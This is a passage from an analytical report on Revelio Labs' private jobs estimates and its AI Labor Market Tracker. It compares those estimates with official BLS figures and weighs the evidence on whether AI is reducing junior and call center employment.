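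In October 2025, the company built a model that predicts the BLS figure from RPLS and the monthly estimate by ADP, which processes payrolls for about a fifth of private-sector workers. The company left out 2021 and 2022, citing the size and volatility of the BLS figures for those years. From January 2023 to August 2025, RPLS and the ADP estimate together accounted for 53 percent of the variation in the BLS figures. That is decent evidence that the agreement doesn't depend entirely on the post-pandemic boom, although job growth was also slowing during those months. Almost half of the variation remains unexplained, even with ADP's payroll records.

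In his independent test of private-sector jobs estimates from 2022 to 2025, Yeh found a correlation with the BLS figures of 0.69 for Revelio and 0.80 for ADP. Both correctly showed a gain or a loss in about 90 percent of months, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the economy was adding jobs in most of them. Revelio came within 25 percent of the official figure in 23 percent of months, compared with 46 percent for ADP. Revelio came within 10 percent in only two of the 48 months.

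### The September 2025 test

The federal government shut down on October 1, 2025, so the BLS could not publish its jobs report for September. On October 2, Revelio Labs' *RPLS US Jobs Report* (2025) put the month's gain at 60,000 jobs. ADP had just reported a loss of 32,000 private-sector jobs. Revelio's economists entered both numbers into their model and predicted that the BLS would have reported a gain of about 38,000. The middle 80 percent of their simulations ranged from a loss of 63,000 to a gain of 138,000.

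The official number, released on November 20, was 119,000, according to Bloomberg's *Employers Added 119,000 Jobs in September, Jobless Rate Rose* (2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025) lowered it to 108,000 in December. The bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026) lowered it to 76,000 in February as part of the annual benchmark, which aligns the agency's survey with nearly complete counts from tax records. The benchmark also cut total job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000.

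The 38,000 was therefore 81,000 too low as a forecast of what the BLS would report, though still inside the range. The original 60,000 looks much better as an estimate of what had happened in the economy, because it is 16,000 below the revised figure and closer to it than the BLS's first number.

But by then Revelio Labs had already cut its September figure from 60,000 to 33,000, after a month, according to *U.S. Shadow Employment Report* (Harrison and Cooper, 2025), a review of private data for the financial news service MNI. The new figure is 43,000 below the revised official number. None of these gaps proves much, because the BLS treats only monthly changes of about 122,000 or more as statistically significant. The official figure could also change again, because the next benchmark, due in early 2027, will revise estimates through March 2026, according to Axios' *The labor market's quiet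 upgrade* (2026).

The cut is also relevant to the company's claim that its revisions over the past four years were about half the size of the BLS's. RPLS did not exist for nearly all of that time, so the comparison must rely on reconstructions of what the company would have published. The first two published months don't show this advantage. By early November, Revelio Labs had lowered its August figure by about 35,000, to 14,500, and its September figure by 27,000. The BLS lowered its August and September figures by 48,000 and 11,000 in its regular monthly revisions, and by another 44,000 and 32,000 in the benchmark.

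### Later months

Revelio Labs' *RPLS US Jobs Report* (2025) for October 2025 showed a net loss of 9,100 jobs, with government losing 22,200. The BLS later reported a loss of 105,000. Federal employment alone fell by 162,000, because many employees who had accepted deferred resignation offers came off the payroll.

Harrison and Cooper had suspected before the official report that RPLS understated the government losses. They wondered whether federal employees had not yet updated their profiles, or had done so earlier in the year. If the updates were still to come, the lag model had failed to account for departures that everyone knew were coming. If employees had updated their profiles earlier, RPLS may have recorded the departures sooner than the BLS, which counts people on paid leave as employed, whereas Revelio Labs leaves out people on leave.

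The table adds the next two editions of Revelio Labs' *RPLS US Jobs Report*, for November (published in 2025) and December (published in 2026). The numbers are in thousands of jobs added or lost.

| Month in 2025 | RPLS, first figure | BLS, first figure | BLS, as of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | +50 | +22 | −70 |
| September | +60 | +119 | +76 |
| October | −9 | −105 | −140 |
| November | −9 | +64 | +41 |
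| December | +71 | +50 | +48 |

The first RPLS figures differed from the revised official ones by an average of 68,000, and the BLS's own first figures differed by 39,000. The comparison covers only five months, and it favors the BLS because the revised figures still draw on the same survey. But RPLS came closer only in September. Its clearest advantage was speed, since its October figure was available on November 6 and the official one not until December 16.

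The most recent comparison is for November 2026. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics Reports US Economy Adds 38k Jobs in November* (2026) was released on December 3. The next day the BLS reported a loss of 6,000 jobs and lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Most economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000, as Carbonaro reported in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). RPLS showed a gain where the BLS showed a loss, but its estimate was closer to the BLS figure than most economists' forecasts were.

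The RPLS sector figures come from EconoTimes' *Revelio Labs Estimates U.S. Nonfarm Employment Rose by 37,600 Jobs in November* (2026), and the BLS figures come from Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The two sets of estimates are close for health care (15,400 jobs added in RPLS, 17,000 at the BLS) and construction (6,700 and 8,000). In leisure and hospitality, RPLS showed a loss of 6,900 jobs and the BLS a loss of 31,000. One would expect a gap there if cooks and hotel cleaners rarely keep profiles, though one month can't establish the cause. RPLS showed a gain of 26,700 jobs in public administration while the BLS showed a loss of 12,000 in government, but the categories differ because Revelio Labs counts public universities under education.

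The unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent in the same official report, largely because about 178,000 people left the labor force. RPLS has no unemployment rate, because a profile can show that someone has left a job but not whether they are looking for another.

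## Measuring and explaining AI's effect on jobs

Profiles and job postings can show that an occupation is shrinking, but not why. To look for an effect of AI, economists rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then check whether the highest-ranked ones have fared worse since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### AI exposure

The ranking uses AI exposure, which Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) defines as the share of a job's activities that AI can credibly do. Zweig's bundles of tasks make a simple version easy to calculate. If task *i* takes up a share *sᵢ* of the job, and *aᵢ* is 1 when AI can do the task and 0 when it can't, then

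exposure = Σ *sᵢaᵢ*

Suppose AI can analyze data and write reports but can't meet clients. An economist who spends 60 percent of the week analyzing data, 30 percent writing reports and 10 percent meeting clients has an exposure of 90 percent. One who spends 10 percent analyzing data, 30 percent writing reports and 60 percent meeting clients has an exposure of 40 percent. A single score for "economists" would hide this difference. Someone also has to decide which tasks AI can do and update the list as AI improves.

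A high score doesn't mean that the employer uses AI or that AI hurts the worker. An accountant whose software does half the work might lose their job or take on twice as many clients.

### Comparing occupations over time

The most exposed fifth of occupations can then serve as the test group and the least exposed fifth as the comparison. For job postings, the calculation looks roughly like this:

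log(postings) = occupation effect + month effect + *βₜ* × *E*

*E* is 1 for the most exposed occupations and 0 for the least exposed, so *βₜ* is the gap that opened between them from October 2022 to month *t*. The occupation effect removes lasting differences in size, and the month effect removes changes that affect both groups equally, such as a general slump. Suppose each group had 1,000 postings in October 2022, and the exposed group now has 600 and the other 900. The slump accounts for the fall from 1,000 to 900, and the gap is 1 − 600/900, or 33 percent.

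Revelio Labs took this design from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used payroll records from ADP. In those records, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were mostly in occupations where AI automates the work instead of assisting with it. The Dallas Fed found a smaller gap in Texas job postings, about 5 percent, when it compared occupations within the same industry.

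Payrolls and postings are separate sources, so the gap is probably real. Its cause is harder to establish, because *βₜ* also includes the effect of anything else that hurt exposed occupations more after 2022, such as the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom or companies moving office work abroad. The economist David Deming suggests remote work as another possible cause in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). He argues that juniors are worth less to an employer when they work from home, and that remote work lets the employer choose experienced people from all over the country.

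Brynjolfsson and his coauthors got similar results after excluding technology firms and occupations that people can do remotely, which weakens two of these objections. Still, in an August update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) calls the patterns descriptive and says the data alone can't establish how much generative AI contributed.

The gap can also widen when workers move from the exposed group to the other, so it is not a count of lost jobs. If each group has 100 workers and five make that move, the groups have 95 and 105. The gap is then 9.5 percent, even though nobody is out of work.

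### The AI Labor Market Tracker

Revelio Labs (2026) launched the tracker on July 28, 2026, and publishes new figures monthly. Zweig told Sowash in the 2026 podcast episode *AI Slop, Supply & the Search Process* that he wanted to describe what was already happening, without speculating about the future. He organized the tracker as he would any market analysis. It covers supply, demand, the resulting employment and wages, the content of the jobs, and how workers and employers find each other.

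The tracker gets most of its data, including degrees and certifications, from the profiles and job postings the company usually uses. It also uses reviews by employees and job applicants, and the notices that larger US employers must file before mass layoffs.

Revelio Labs' *Ben Zweig on CNBC* (2026) includes the launch figures. Since ChatGPT's release, employment had grown about 4 percent less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, and the gap was wider among younger workers. Employers needed more than five postings to make one hire. That ratio had been rising for six years, so AI can't have started the rise, though chatbot-polished applications may make good candidates harder to identify.

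Another measure tracks the mix of activities across the economy. In June 2026 the mix differed by 8.4 percentage points from a year earlier, and most of the change came from within occupations, while people's titles stayed the same. This is the best support so far for Zweig's case that analysts should count tasks. But the measure relies on descriptions of work, which can change when the work doesn't, for example when an employer starts writing job ads with a chatbot.

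By the September edition, the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations had narrowed from 40 percent in July to 29 percent, which means postings for the most exposed occupations rose 18 percent relative to the least exposed in two months. AI did not get worse over the summer, so a gap that changes this fast must reflect something besides what AI can do.

The employment gap widened while the gap in job postings narrowed. The blogger Alex Goryachev cites a later tracker figure of about 6 percent for the employment gap. Both changes can happen at once because postings reflect only new hiring, while employment reflects years of it. As long as employers hire less in exposed occupations, the employment gap keeps growing, even if the hiring shortfall is shrinking.

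The tracker's small movements deserve little weight because its figures differ between editions. In August, Revelio Labs reported that complaints about recruiters who stop replying had risen by about 9 percent since October 2022. In the September edition, the rise is 3 percent for July, followed by a fall of 1 percent. According to Sowash's summary of the first edition, 93 percent of the change in activities happened within occupations. The September edition's figure for July is 89 percent.

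### Companies that adopt AI

Exposure scores can't distinguish companies that use AI from those that don't. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) tried to do this with Revelio's data on 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. They count a firm as an adopter once it advertises for a "GenAI integrator", someone who will bring generative AI into its operations. After adoption, junior employment at these firms fell sharply relative to non-adopters, while senior employment stayed mostly steady. Their May 2026 version, which covers 65 million workers, adds a theory that junior employment fell because AI takes over some junior tasks and also raises productivity, so the firm needs fewer people for the same output.

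The tracker uses their definition of an adopter but gives a different result. Adopters had increased their headcount by 27 percent relative to other firms since October 2022, with senior jobs up 31 percent and junior jobs up 6 percent. Their ratio of juniors to seniors therefore fell by about 19 percent relative to other firms (1.06/1.31 ≈ 0.81). Both studies show a shift toward experienced workers, but adopters' junior employment relative to other firms rose in the tracker and fell in the other study.

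The later end date might explain part of the disagreement, and so might the way each study handles growth before adoption, since Revelio Labs acknowledges that adopters were already growing faster. If they had been growing 6.7 percent a year faster all along, the 27 percent gap would have appeared by June 2026 even if AI had no effect.

A third study uses companies' AI spending and headcounts instead of job ads. In *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, Kharazian (2026) describes how economists at Ramp, a financial technology company, and Revelio Labs linked the two at more than 21,000 US firms. Firms that spent heavily on AI grew by about 10 percent over the following two years, and their entry-level headcount grew by 12 percent. Those that spent little showed no significant change.

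Spending is a better sign of AI use than job ads, since a company can buy chatbot subscriptions without hiring an integrator. But the title overstates the result. The adopters were already larger and faster-growing than other companies, and more likely to have venture capital. They may also have grown by taking business from competitors. If an adopter adds ten jobs by winning customers from a rival that then cuts fifteen, AI has reduced employment by five jobs, but a study of adopters will show a gain of ten.

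### Caution or replacement

Zweig accepts that demand for entry-level workers has dropped in jobs exposed to AI. In late 2025 he told The Strategy Skills Podcast that he did not think companies were already replacing these workers with AI. He thought employers were unsure what was coming and so preferred experienced workers as the safer choice. Junior employees are cheaper, but they need training, and it takes longer to find out whether they were worth hiring. He saw too little evidence to call the drop permanent.

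If AI is replacing junior workers, their numbers should fall mainly at companies that use AI, and only after those companies adopt it. The economist Anders Humlum makes this point in OPB's report and cites the Ramp study as evidence against replacement. If employers are cutting back out of caution, as Zweig suggests, hiring should also fall at companies that haven't deployed AI. According to the tracker, employers are cutting back on jobs exposed to AI whether or not they have deployed it, which also supports Zweig's explanation. Hosseini and Lichtinger's results support replacement.

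None of these studies measures how individual employees work. A senior analyst with a personal chatbot subscription may no longer need an assistant, even though the company has never advertised for an integrator or paid for an AI tool. Researchers would count that company as a non-adopter and interpret the missing assistant as a sign of caution.

In their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for shocks to each firm, so general nervousness that makes a company hire fewer juniors of every kind can't explain their result. Caution could explain it only if employers were wary specifically of hiring for work that AI might soon do. The losses are concentrated in occupations that AI automates, which fits replacement better, though employers who only expect automation would cut back in the same ones.

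Revelio Labs' *Is AI responsible for the rise in entry-level unemployment?* (2025) reports that 10 percentage points more exposure to AI was associated with 11 percent less demand for entry-level roles, after accounting for industry and time. Both explanations predict this result, so it doesn't settle the question either.

Output would be a better test. A company that has replaced its juniors with AI should get as much done without them, while one that is only delaying hiring should have overworked seniors or a backlog. Timing would also help, because hiring should recover where AI turns out to be less capable than employers feared. The narrower postings gap in September may be an early sign of such a recovery, but one movement in a volatile series is weak evidence.

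Zweig's second explanation is in tension with his first. He suggested that experienced workers were doing better partly because they know how to coordinate work, while companies have usually hired juniors to carry out tasks. This difference would hurt juniors more than before only if carrying out tasks had become less valuable, and the obvious reason is that AI now does some of those tasks.

### Call centers

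Answering customers' questions is close to what a chatbot does, so if AI is replacing workers, the effect should appear early in call centers. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by Revelio Labs in October 2026, Caelan Wilkie-Rogers puts worldwide call center employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the last eight of 70 quarterly readings since 2009. The decline began in high-income countries.

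Wilkie-Rogers also compares call centers with other office work in middle-income countries. The two grew together until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, other office work has kept growing while call centers have stalled or shrunk, which a general slump can't explain. Half of the call center workers who move on end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent reach technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher.

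Data from the Philippines, one of the industry's main centers, seem to contradict the study. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan cites an industry association's report that contact center and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of about 3.7 percent to 1.68 million. But the category is broader than call centers, and employment can grow in one country while falling worldwide.

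AI could even increase the trade of labor across borders. The economist Emma Harrington, quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that this trade gets easier when language is less of a barrier. Some of the jobs that disappeared in rich countries may therefore have moved abroad instead of being replaced by chatbots. Online profiles also overrepresent white-collar workers, which makes estimates for call centers less certain.

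Punongbayan also mentions a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped support workers solve 15 percent more problems per hour. If the number of problems stayed the same, companies would need 13 percent fewer people (1 − 1/1.15). If lower costs brought in 15 percent more work, they would need as many people as before. A total such as the Philippine one shows the net of both effects, and Punongbayan warns that it can't isolate AI's effect.

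### Three conditions for mass unemployment

Zweig says the risk of technological unemployment depends on how fast companies adopt AI, how fast workers retrain or change careers, and how freely employers and workers can rearrange jobs. Nobody would lose a job to AI if companies ignored it, and workers who could switch careers instantly would move to work that AI can't do. He thinks the freedom to rearrange jobs matters most, because people whose jobs can change don't have to leave them.

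Zweig is nervous about licensed occupations because their workers can't easily switch to new tasks when AI takes over old ones. A phlebotomist, for example, gets into trouble for doing much besides drawing blood. Zweig has similar worries about accountants and lawyers. No licensing board limits what consultants do, so they can drop the tasks AI takes over and find others.

But a license also restricts who else may do the work, and the restriction can cover software. Zweig told Sowash there is now a shortage of radiologists, who are licensed doctors, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted there would be none left. Licensing may make a job harder to rearrange, but it can also slow adoption, Zweig's first condition. Consultants lack that protection, so their clients can use AI for tasks the consultants used to do without getting anyone's permission.

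Zweig worried in late 2025 that many people, especially older workers, take too long to retrain. The tracker then showed students adapting quickly, with computer science and IT study down 28 percent since 2022. He finds their speed encouraging but thinks they may have moved in the wrong direction, because AI agents, which carry out whole sequences of steps, are hard to use, and people with technical training have an advantage in using them.

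Zweig doesn't expect big spikes in unemployment. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that growth would bring a 15-hour work week. Zweig told Sowash that Keynes, if anything, underestimated the growth, but people found more to do. Zweig also cites Say's law, the idea that supply creates its own demand, so if an economy can produce more, people will find uses for the extra output. That is a good argument that there will be more work, but it doesn't show that people will do it. If AI can also do the new tasks, output can grow without much hiring.

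### Tasks and coordination

Zweig answered that objection on The Strategy Skills Podcast in late 2025. He said that AI carries out tasks, but people still do the coordinating that he counts as part of every job. He allowed that agents might come to coordinate some subtasks, but said the whole process would then become one larger task that someone would have to coordinate with other tasks.

The first part of this is out of date. Developers now run teams of agents in which one agent divides up a job, assigns the parts to others and combines the results. That covers much of the work Zweig had reserved for people. Dividing and combining work this way is easier when a computer can check each result, as it can with much software, but few office projects can be checked like that. Even so, agent teams are hard to reconcile with Zweig's view at the time that AI was still best at summarizing information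 and that people extrapolated too much from its progress.

The second part still holds, since a person sets the goal for the whole team. But it would hold in almost any case, because however much the agents coordinate, Zweig can point to a level above them. We also can't infer much from it about how many people will have jobs at that level. If one person can supervise work that used to need thirty people, a human is still coordinating, but the other twenty-nine need other work.

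Zweig told Sowash in 2026 that the shift from chatbots to agents was "definitely happening". He had tried an agent called OpenClaw and found it intimidating, although he considers himself fairly technical. His emphasis had moved from what AI can't do to who can use it. Difficulty of use is a less durable obstacle, because software companies have an incentive to make agents easier to use.
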